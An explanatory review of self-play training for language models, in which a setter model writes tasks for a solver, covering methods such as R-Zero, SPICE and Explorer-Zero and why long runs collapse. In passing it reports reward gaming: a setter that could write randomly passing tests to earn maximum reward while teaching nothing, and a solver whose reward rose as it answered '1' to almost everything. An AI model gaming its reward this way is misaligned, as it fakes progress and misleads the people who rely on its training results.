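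Despite the bad labels, the solver improved for three rounds. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after the first round, 48.4 after the second and 49.1 after the third, then fell in the fourth. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning, but according to the project page for *R-Zero*, this figure comes from an average that includes mathematics. The results table for general reasoning alone shows a gain of 4.8 points.

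Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same four base models. R-Zero scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points higher in mathematics on all of them, even though Absolute Zero had far more reliable answers to learn from. This is probably because R-Zero trained on mathematics problems and Absolute Zero trained on programming problems. In the original maze experiments, too, results depended on how closely the practice matched the test.

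Other researchers have found similar or worse error rates in majority votes:

- *Tempo-Zero* (2026) concerns questions about videos, for which a program can compute the right answer. The majority would have been wrong on 56.8 per cent of the training questions with a 4B model and 48.2 per cent with an 8B one. Filtering by agreement would not have solved the problem, because it would still have kept a wrong label for 21.3 per cent of the smaller model's questions.
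- In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35 per cent by the fifth round, with the model DeepSeek-R1 as the reference.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

This last result shows a conflict in the method, because an effective setter moves the solver toward questions on which voting is least reliable.

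Wrong labels probably do more harm when they follow a pattern. If the solver makes a different mistake on each question, the errors may partly cancel out, but if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, every vote reinforces that answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case: a small Qwen model trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent.

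One remedy is to use the vote only to suggest an answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) then uses a formal proof to decide whether to reward that answer. When no proof went through, giving no reward led to an average score 4.8 points higher than rewarding the majority answer. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a third model as a judge so that self-play can include open-ended tasks, where no formal check exists, but the judge's mistakes become another source of wrong rewards.

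### Theorems, documents and broken software

Formal mathematics avoids the labelling problem. In the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, the setter, or conjecturer, writes new theorems in a formal language and the solver tries to prove them. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the setter aims for theorems just beyond the solver's current ability, and the solver also keeps working on its original training theorems. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the solver can't learn a false proof from a false theorem, though it may waste time trying to prove one.

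However, the checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's theorems tend to concentrate on particular topics even when it starts from varied examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the two roles as asymmetric but cooperative, since the setter gains nothing from theorems that the solver can't prove.

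Another objection applies to both Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a model practising with no outside material can't gain knowledge beyond what it already has and what the rules of its environment imply. They point out that someone alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

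Documents are one source of outside knowledge. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the setter passages from 20,000 web documents. (One of the researchers was Sukhbaatar, who had introduced the Alice and Bob game eight years earlier.) The setter writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing it. The solver makes eight attempts, and the setter's reward is

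exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02),

where v = s(1 − s) is the variance of the results. The reward is 1 at a solve rate of 0.5, about 0.28 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.04 at 0 or 1.

SPICE raised the average score over a set of mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for all four models that the researchers tried:

| Model | Before | After SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 |
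| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 32.4 |

SPICE also beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on every model, in tests that the SPICE researchers ran themselves with the original code. This supports the argument for using outside material, although SPICE's documents, which covered mathematics and general subjects, may have matched the benchmarks better than Absolute Zero's programs did.

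The documents make correct answers more likely but don't guarantee them. The system checks a question's format but doesn't check whether the setter read the passage correctly. Some questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. If two of its eight guesses are right, the setter gets a reward of 0.82, nearly as much as for a question of ideal difficulty.

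With real software, the setter can build tasks from existing code, and running tests provides a strict check on the solutions. In the system that Wei and colleagues built at Meta, the setter takes a working codebase, breaks it, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver sees those test changes in reverse, as a description of what the code should do, and has to fix the bug. Restoring the original code would fix it, so the task is known to have a solution.

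The system runs the code to check each bug before the solver sees it. A minimum number of tests must pass on the original code and fail on the broken version. Each changed file must also contribute to the bug, so restoring that file alone has to fix at least one failing test. To stop the solver from cheating, the system deletes the version history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before marking a repair.

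The setter loses 1 point for a bug that fails the checks and 0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver fixes the bug, so a bug fixed in 10% of attempts earns 0.82 and one fixed in half of them earns 0.1. Even with this reward, a setter given simple instructions made superficial one-line changes, so the researchers told it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. They also reused the solver's failed repairs as new bugs, which look more like the mistakes programmers make.

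The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained with the same settings on human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the self-play training never did, so the model improved on a kind of task it had not practised. However, people had written all the software used in its training.

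*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same division of roles to agents that answer questions by searching for information. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for planning problems such as scheduling, with commercial optimisation software as the verifier. The setter writes a problem in words, along with matching equations and code to solve them. Its reward depends on whether the equations have a solution, whether the code finds it, and whether the constraints interact in complex enough ways. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate, which suggests that the solve rate is mainly useful where nobody knows how to describe a good problem. Solving the equations doesn't establish that the words describe the same problem.

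### Explorer-Zero and the return of acted-out tasks

Many jobs for language models involve a long series of actions, such as using several apps to split a bill. A setter that only writes requests can't easily tell which ones are possible in such an environment. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the setter therefore carries out the task first, as Alice did.

The setter first explores, then declares a task and tries to complete it, and it can mark subtasks as done. In a simulated kitchen, for example, it might find an apple, wash it and put it in the fridge. The system saves the state of the environment at each marked subtask and at the end. When the setter finishes, it writes the final description of the task, such as "put a clean apple in the fridge".

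The environment then resets, as in the repeat game, and the solver gets only the written description. It earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the state the setter reached. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the subtask states it passed through, so reaching one of two earns 0.5. No person or model has to judge the result.

The partial credit addresses the problem of sparse reward. If the solver makes G attempts and earns only 1 or 0 for each, the probability that every attempt gets the same reward is

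s^G + (1 − s)^G.

The solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. With eight attempts and a solve rate of 0.05, this happens about 66 per cent of the time. If all eight attempts fail but each had an even chance of completing one subtask or none, the probability that they all score the same is only 0.8 per cent. In the AppWorld tests below, about 22 per cent of attempts earned nothing by the end of training, compared with 39 per cent when the researchers removed the subtasks.

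The scoring rule is flawed because a solver that reaches every subtask state but ends in the wrong place earns 1, the same as for success. A solver can also do everything in the description and still fail if the description leaves out something that the saved state requires. The system checks that every app or object in the description appeared in the setter's run, and it treats interchangeable objects, such as two apples, as the same, but these measures can't catch every mismatch.

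The setter receives a difficulty reward of 1 − |2s − 1|, plus small bonuses for each distinct subtask and each kind of action it uses. In AppWorld, a larger share of the setter's actions contributed to the final task when it marked subtasks than when it did not, even though the bonuses could have encouraged it to add irrelevant steps.

The researchers tested the method in three text-based environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores, ScienceWorld simple science experiments, and AppWorld everyday apps. They used a 4B model for the first two and a 30B model for the AppWorld results shown here. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks completed.

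| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

Explorer-Zero beat the other two self-play methods, Self-Challenging Agents and a version of R-Zero, in every test. In Self-Challenging Agents, a setter that doesn't learn writes each task along with a program to check the solution. The R-Zero version took a majority vote over the solver's final states instead of its answers, and used the most common state as the goal.

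Explorer-Zero scored 59.67 per cent on AppWorld, compared with 62.65 per cent for training on human-written tasks. The gap is small, given that results varied by about two to three points between repeated evaluations. The result is useful because AppWorld's creators reported spending five months generating its data. The gaps were wider on ScienceWorld, at almost seven points, and on ALFWorld, at more than ten. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best results, but that agent also had 200 extra training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of self-play from that of more practice.

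Another experiment compared acted-out tasks with written ones more directly. In the written version, the setter wrote each task from a description of the environment, and the solver's most common final state served as the goal.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tasks, goal by majority | 59.29 | 4.80 | 29.46 |
| Acted-out tasks | 65.71 | 24.70 | 45.83 |
| Acted-out tasks with partial credit | 84.29 | 42.92 | 59.67 |

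(The ALFWorld figures come from a different set of test tasks from those in the previous table.) Acting out the tasks helped in all three environments, most of all in ScienceWorld, where the version with written tasks did no better than the untrained model. But without partial credit for subtasks, the acted-out version scored below Self-Challenging Agents on both ScienceWorld and AppWorld. Explorer-Zero's lead over its strongest rival therefore depends on the subtasks as well as on the setter's exploration. The two are connected, because the setter has to act to record the subtask states.

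### What leading laboratories have disclosed

Meta developed SPICE and conducted the study on software bugs, Tencent's Seattle laboratory led R-Zero, and Qualcomm and ETH Zurich developed Explorer-Zero. The software study started from an intermediate version of Meta's Code World Model. SPICE, R-Zero and Explorer-Zero used openly available models with at most 30 billion parameters.

These papers show that large companies are experimenting with the method, but not whether any of them uses it to train its most capable models. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders know about self-improvement work inside frontier laboratories only from what those laboratories choose to publish. If a laboratory hasn't published anything about using the method, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't use it.

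## Why do long runs stall or collapse?

Language models usually improve in the first few rounds of self-play, then stop improving or get worse. R-Zero's score had fallen by its fourth round. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0 per cent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 per cent by round 15.

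At least three failures can cause this:

- The setter finds tasks that earn it reward but teach the solver nothing.
- The setter's tasks become alike, so the solver keeps practising the same few skills.
- The solver's answers become so uniform that it always or never succeeds at a given task. Solve rates are then all 0 or 1, and the setter's reward no longer shows it which tasks to write.

Tasks with wrong or ambiguous answers can also get into the training data. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) names two risks to stability: invalid or uninformative tasks, and a solver that specialises too narrowly.

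### Tasks that earn reward but teach nothing

In an appendix to their study of software bugs, Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough setter could stop teaching the solver. A setter rewarded on the solve rate, s, does best by keeping it at one particular value. That value is about a/(a + b) for a reward of the form sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, and about 0.2 for their own reward with eight attempts per bug. Because the reward doesn't depend on why the solver fails, a setter that writes the tests could write one that passes at random 20 per cent of the time. The solver would have nothing to learn, and the setter would keep getting its highest expected reward indefinitely. Requiring each test to give the same result when rerun wouldn't help, because the setter could make the result depend on a scrambled version of the solver's code, which is unpredictable but repeatable.

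A setter with less freedom could still concentrate on one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the setter assigns long multiplication and adds digits whenever the solver improves. This keeps the solve rate at the best value for the setter, but the solver never practises anything else. Similarly, Alice mostly taught the worm to swim one way.

Wei and colleagues contrast this with Go and chess, where they expect more self-play to keep producing stronger players. For a setter and solver, they recommend basing tasks on a wide range of real code and keeping the setter close to its original instructions, so that it never discovers its best strategy. They present the danger as theoretical.

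In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw a real setter drift toward useless tasks over a run of about 200 rounds. They wanted to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean theorems, which they used for both training and evaluation. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of a 7B theorem-proving model, each in a different role. The setter sees a target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. Only the setter and solver learn during the run.

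The setter's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve = 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0 or s is in the top 30 per cent of the batch

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

The guide scores relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4, as for a convoluted conclusion with unrelated clauses, sets the guide's whole score to zero, which makes the reward zero at any solve rate. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which the program then rescales along with the rest of the batch.

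For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained a solver on the targets alone with plain reinforcement learning, using the best of three learning rules after tuning the learning rate for each. They then fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once, to project where it would level off. Self-play was projected to level off at 67.1 per cent, about 7 points above plain reinforcement learning, and it passed the projected limit for plain reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. It also overtook STP, the earlier self-play method for theorems, after about a million generated proofs.

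Two of the paper's other comparisons are less fair. Self-play proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning never proved, but it generated twice as many proofs, and a second run of reinforcement learning would probably have proved some of those targets too. The 7B model proved more targets than a 671B model, but it had eight attempts at each target in every round, while the 671B model had only four attempts at each target in total.

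The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the method changed.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete method | Projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Projected ceiling of 65.5% |
| Setter frozen, no guide | Better than reinforcement learning, worse than a trained setter without a guide |
| Setter not shown the targets, no guide | No better than reinforcement learning |
| Different learning rule for the solver (CISPO) | No better than the same rule without a setter |

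Without the guide, the setter came to write long theorems whose conclusions joined several statements with "or". Over 80 per cent of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and its conclusions grew on average to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. For one target about side lengths, the guided setter wrote a theorem that assumed an order for the lengths, a useful step because the proof must treat such cases separately, while the unguided setter wrote a convoluted list of alternatives. The unguided setter also produced far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but the solver proved fewer targets.

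However, the measured harm was small, with the two ceilings only 1.6 points apart. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for their main run to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1 per cent (one standard deviation), and removing the last 30 per cent of the run lowered it by 1.6 per cent. The gap is therefore close to the method's uncertainty. The guided version was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence for the guide.

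Showing the setter the unsolved targets made a bigger difference. Self-play clearly beat reinforcement learning when the setter had the targets but no guide, and had no advantage when the setter had neither. The frozen setter did worse than the trained ones because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that setter wrote and ran out of useful practice.

The guide also depended on the researchers, who watched a long test run, noted flaws in the theorems and told the guide to score such theorems lower. In a longer run, a setter might produce theorems with other flaws, and a guide that doesn't learn would keep rewarding them. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a guide that learns.

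### When the solver's answers become uniform

CISPO, the other learning rule in the table, compares each attempt with the average for the same theorem. Under this rule, the solver's entropy (the spread of its probabilities over possible next words) fell quickly, so its attempts at any given theorem became nearly identical. It came to prove most theorems in all eight attempts or in none. If it succeeds at a theorem with probability 0.99, all eight attempts succeed 92 per cent of the time. The setter earned nothing for theorems with solve rates of 0 or 1, so it had almost no signal to learn from.

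In the main runs, the solver learned only from correct proofs, and only for theorems with a solve rate of at most 0.5. Its entropy stayed stable, and its solve rates were spread out enough for the setter to learn. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the two agents help each other, because new theorems keep the solver's answers varied, which gives the setter a useful reward.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* reports that entropy also falls in Absolute Zero. It fell more slowly when the setter's role received no training, probably because the shared model then had fewer updates. Changing the setter's reward from 1 − s to R-Zero's 1 − |2s − 1|, which favours tasks of middling difficulty, had little effect on entropy and lowered the final accuracy by 2 per cent.

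### Bad tasks in the training data

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which tasks enter the training data matters more than the rewards, which much of the work on collapse tries to improve. They used Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts the output of the setter's program. A filter admits a program to the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, the system trains on anything in a readable format.

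Pu and colleagues also varied what the two agents were rewarded for. In some runs, the solver earned 1 for giving the true output; in others, each of its 16 answers earned the share of answers that agreed with it. The setter earned 1 − s, where s was the share of the solver's answers that matched the true output in some runs and the output the setter had claimed in others. The researchers tested seven of the eight combinations with Qwen3-4B-Base, first in Python and then in a toy language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The last two columns give the percentage of test problems solved. The untrained model solved about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the toy language.

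| Filter | Setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

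In Python, the solver learned well with the filter on, even if its reward never depended on the truth. Every version fell almost to zero without the filter.

Bad tasks can do harm even though they should earn little reward. As with majority voting, a solver rewarded for agreement can get the full reward for a consistent mistake. Without the filter, nearly all its answers agreed within about 200 steps, and nearly all were wrong. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the training data filled up with programs whose output can change between runs, for example with the order in which Python happens to store a set. Matching the recorded output of such a program is partly luck, so the solver learns little from the reward.

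In the toy language, which can't produce ambiguous programs, solvers rewarded for the true output did not collapse without the filter, but they didn't clearly learn either. Each toy score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between 58 and 61 per cent is not meaningful. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so that failure doesn't require ambiguous programs.

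With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the setter was better informed, meaning that its reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues explain that this setter wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. The effect may not be general, because in the toy language the solver finished with a higher score under the better-informed setter (38 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under the other).

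The researchers also let in a fixed share of the programs that the filter would have rejected (the "leak"), using the version in which neither reward depended on the true output. Accuracy on Python output prediction was 67.4 per cent with no leak, 66.8 per cent with a 5 per cent leak and 65.1 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. The problem was visible much earlier in the training data, where the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak of only 5 per cent. A test score that averaged in other kinds of problem did not reveal the collapse, as it was still slightly above its starting value at a 40 per cent leak.

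In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 per cent leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the filter stayed strict. The late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the beginning, which is odd and suggests that results may vary a lot from run to run.

A strict filter prevented collapse, but the runs still stalled. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the setter supplied new tasks, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals entered the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the requirement that tasks be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. Absolute Zero already uses this kind of filter, so a missing filter can't explain a stall there.

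### Questions that differ only in wording

R-Zero's penalty for similar wording applies only within a batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of repetition that the penalty misses. The setter can reuse questions from earlier rounds, or put the same calculation into different stories, such as chickens and rabbits in one and cars and wheels in another. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it labelled as repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent during R-Zero's training.

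Their method, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past questions. A second model translates each question into a short program with generic variable names, so two questions that need the same calculation look alike whatever their stories. The setter then loses reward according to

penalty = ½·max(0, m − 0.5) + ½·max(0, a − 0.25),

where m is the similarity to the closest earlier question and a is the average similarity to all of them. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, which is half of the highest difficulty reward that a question can earn in this version. The solver also practises some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

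The table shows average mathematics scores.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero at its best | R-Zero after five rounds | R-Diverse after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

With R-Diverse, the share of repeats fell from 59 to 53 per cent. Removing the memory, including the practice on old questions, lowered the smaller model's score to 49.6, and comparing questions by wording instead of by program lowered it to 50.5. Both versions stayed well above R-Zero's 42.9, so either part alone seems to prevent most of the fall. R-Diverse still treats the solver's majority answer as correct, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole reason for R-Zero's decline, unless more varied questions also led to better labels.

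Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that almost all of the narrowing in R-Zero's questions happened between the first and second rounds. Counting overlapping words did not reveal this. For each batch, their remedy blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the setter's tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model chooses from as it writes), so the setter can't settle on a few fixed phrases.

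With an 8B model, blocking 25 per cent of the tokens raised the average score after five rounds from 39.4 to 43.8. A 4B model gained one point with 15 per cent blocked but lost 1.8 points with 25 per cent blocked. The questions became more varied in wording and content but less reliable. In the last round with the 8B model, the setter's own answer was right for 32 per cent of its questions, compared with 38 per cent without blocking. When an 8B setter wrote questions for a 4B solver, blocking lowered the score by 1.4 points.

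These gains could have come from something else in the loop, such as a better match between setter and solver. To test this, Dineen and colleagues took the last-round questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Its average score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with the ordinary questions and to 41.3 with those from the restricted setter. Wrong labels can't easily explain the difference, so this is good evidence that the restricted setter's questions were better practice.

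But variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. Two other methods, which limit how fast the setter's word choices become predictable, raised the 8B score to about 41.5 while barely changing the length of the questions or their other basic features. Dineen and colleagues also blocked 5 per cent of tokens in a model trained on school mathematics without a setter. The model's entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 without blocking and ended nearly four times as high with it. Accuracy was about the same in both cases. Uniform answers can therefore develop without self-play, and preventing them doesn't always make the model more accurate.

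The two groups also got different results from R-Zero. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 4B model lost nearly all its gains by the fifth round, while the 8B model kept most of them. Dineen and colleagues found the reverse: their 4B model was still eight points above its untrained score, while their 8B model was only half a point above. Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the setter's stated answer instead of the majority vote, and they used different test settings, so the details of a run may affect how badly it declines.

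### Running out of new information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, March 2026) offers a more general explanation. In a closed loop, the tasks, answers and marks all come from the same pretrained model, so it is unclear how the solver could learn anything new. Liu and colleagues argue that a limited learner can still gain by working out what the model contains only implicitly. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, so a setter can with little effort write problems that take real work to solve. This can keep the solver learning for a while, but they argue that the system must produce more learnable information with each round to keep improving.

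They measure this with epiplexity, a recent quantity that estimates how much structure a learner has to absorb from a set of data. A model reads the data one token at a time and learns as it goes. The estimate is

Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(zᵢ)],

where Pᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token zᵢ before learning from it, and P_M(zᵢ) is the probability it gives after training on everything. If the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, that token contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Trivial text contributes little because the model can predict it from the start. Random text contributes little because the model never learns to predict it.

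Liu and colleagues applied this measure to a small self-play run based on Absolute Zero. The amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. Tasks whose answer was a program contained much more of it than tasks whose answer was an input or output. The experiment fits their argument but doesn't show that a lack of information caused the stall. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that learnable information is not always useful for the task. As remedies, they propose updating the setter and verifier as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity as training continues, and having it seek out external material.

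Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers and record its average prediction error. They then measure its error on the next round's data. The difference between the two errors is the information gain, and a value near zero means the new round's data is similar to the old. In the 15-round R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Entropy, variety of wording and the variance of the rewards gave no such warning.

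Wang and colleagues report the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tracked, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse. The gain fell below their threshold one to four rounds before each peak. Greater variety may therefore delay the decline without preventing it.

Stopping training when the gain stayed low for two rounds raised the average score across the six runs from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the average from picking each run's best moment. Stopping at the right time avoids the damage but doesn't make further progress possible. The measure also can't distinguish useful material from nonsense, since a round of gibberish would be hard to predict from the round before.

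### What separates the explanations

Pu and colleagues varied the filter and the rewards separately, so their experiment separates those two causes better than the others do. It supports filtering where a task can have an ambiguous answer. Bailey and colleagues worked in Lean, where the solver can't get a reward for a false proof of a false theorem. The closest match in Pu and colleagues' study is the toy language with a reward for the true output, where removing the filter did not cause collapse. This helps explain why the unguided setter in Lean could write so many pointless theorems and still be useful. Wrong answers and pointless tasks are different problems, and Pu and colleagues note that a filter and a guide could work together.

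The experiment with the guide isolates one part of the setter's reward, but the effect was barely larger than the uncertainty. A better reward might still help more. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that equally difficult tasks can differ in how much they teach, and a reward based only on the solve rate cannot account for that difference.

Among the tests of variety, training a fresh model on confirmed questions comes closest to isolating the effect of the tasks themselves. But it doesn't show which feature of the questions helped, because the restricted setter's questions were longer and more varied, and their epiplexity was about 35 per cent higher. The test therefore can't separate lost variety from a lack of new information, which overlap anyway because a repeated question contains little that is new.

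The information argument has the weakest experimental support so far. Wang and colleagues raised their model's average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points by adding outside data after self-play had stalled. But extra data often helps a model, whatever caused the stall. A better test would compare training on outside data with the same amount of additional self-play.

Changing the solver's learning rule in Lean showed that uniform answers can leave the setter with nothing to learn from, but in other systems they may be a later symptom. In Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, the tasks stopped bringing anything new before the solver's answers narrowed. Information gain reached zero in round 3, when the solver averaged 2.7 distinct correct solutions in eight attempts. That average was 2.6 in round 4, then fell to 2.1 by round 8 and 1.4 by round 15.

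## How much does training the task-setter add?

A solver may improve in self-play because it gets many new tasks to practise on, and also because the setter learns which tasks the solver needs. Either would raise the solver's score, so separating the two effects requires a comparison with an untrained setter.

If the setter and solver are separate models, researchers can freeze the setter, which then writes the same kinds of task throughout the run. If one model plays both roles, they can train it only on its answers. The setter then earns no reward, but it still changes because both roles use the same weights.

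### Setters that don't learn

Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Absolute Zero only on its answers. It averaged 45.4 on coding and mathematics, compared with 46.8 when the model also learned from the setter's reward. The model had started at 39.8, so about four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on that reward. Showing the setter some of its earlier tasks made a bigger difference, since the average fell to 43.8 when they replaced those examples with a fixed prompt. They concluded that training the setter helps but may not be the most critical part of the method for now.

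Even that 1.4-point difference may not come from better tasks. Jiang and colleagues point out that when one model plays both roles, learning to write valid problems also makes it better at solving them.

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) avoids this complication by using separate models. The setter reads a passage of mathematical text, then writes a question and its answer. Its reward is 1.1 − s, where s is the solve rate, plus a small bonus for variety. The reward is zero if s is 0.2 or less, which discourages questions with wrong answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with Absolute Zero's combined average for comparison. The dual-play models' "before" scores already reflect a short period of training on the required format.

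| Method and model | Before self-play | Untrained setter | Trained setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Dual-play, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Dual-play, Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Dual-play, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Dual-play, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Dual-play, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Dual-play, Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

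The trained setter did better than the frozen one with all six dual-play models, by 2.4 points on average. If training made no difference, six wins out of six would happen about one time in 64. But the frozen setter produced between half and nine-tenths of the improvement, depending on the model.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that training the setter helps. In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), which trains a 4B model to reason about space in images, freezing the setter lowered the average score by 1.16 points. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that a weak frozen setter, a 3B base model, can make the solver worse. The method checks new tasks only lightly, so bad tasks may build up when the setter can't adapt.

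Depending on the reward, training can also make a setter worse than a frozen one. In the dual-play study, removing the variety bonus lowered the 1.7B solver's average to 34.7, below the 36.1 it reached with a frozen setter.

### Rewarding the setter for measured improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward the setter according to how much the solver improves. Their method, SOAR, is for problems so hard that the model rarely succeeds during ordinary training and so has little to learn from. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in several collections of competition mathematics, kept only the problems it never solved, and split these evenly into a training set and a test set.

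The setter and solver both start as copies of this model. One round goes as follows.

1. The setter writes 256 questions with answers, which the program divides into four groups of 64. The setter never sees the hard problems, and nothing checks its answers.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each group for ten steps, which makes 16 short training runs.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. A group's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before this practice.
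4. The program normally discards the copies. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, it makes one of the improved copies the new solver, and the setter has to find something further to teach.

Suppose the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right, and copies of it trained on one group of questions get three right on average. Every question in that group then receives a reward of 2/64, or about 0.03, including any that didn't help the solver improve.

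After training the setters, Sundaram and colleagues had each one write 128 questions, then trained new solvers on those questions and the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are two of the problem collections.

| Training material | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
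| Hard problems and questions from a setter rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and questions from SOAR's setter | 19.1 | 11.2 |
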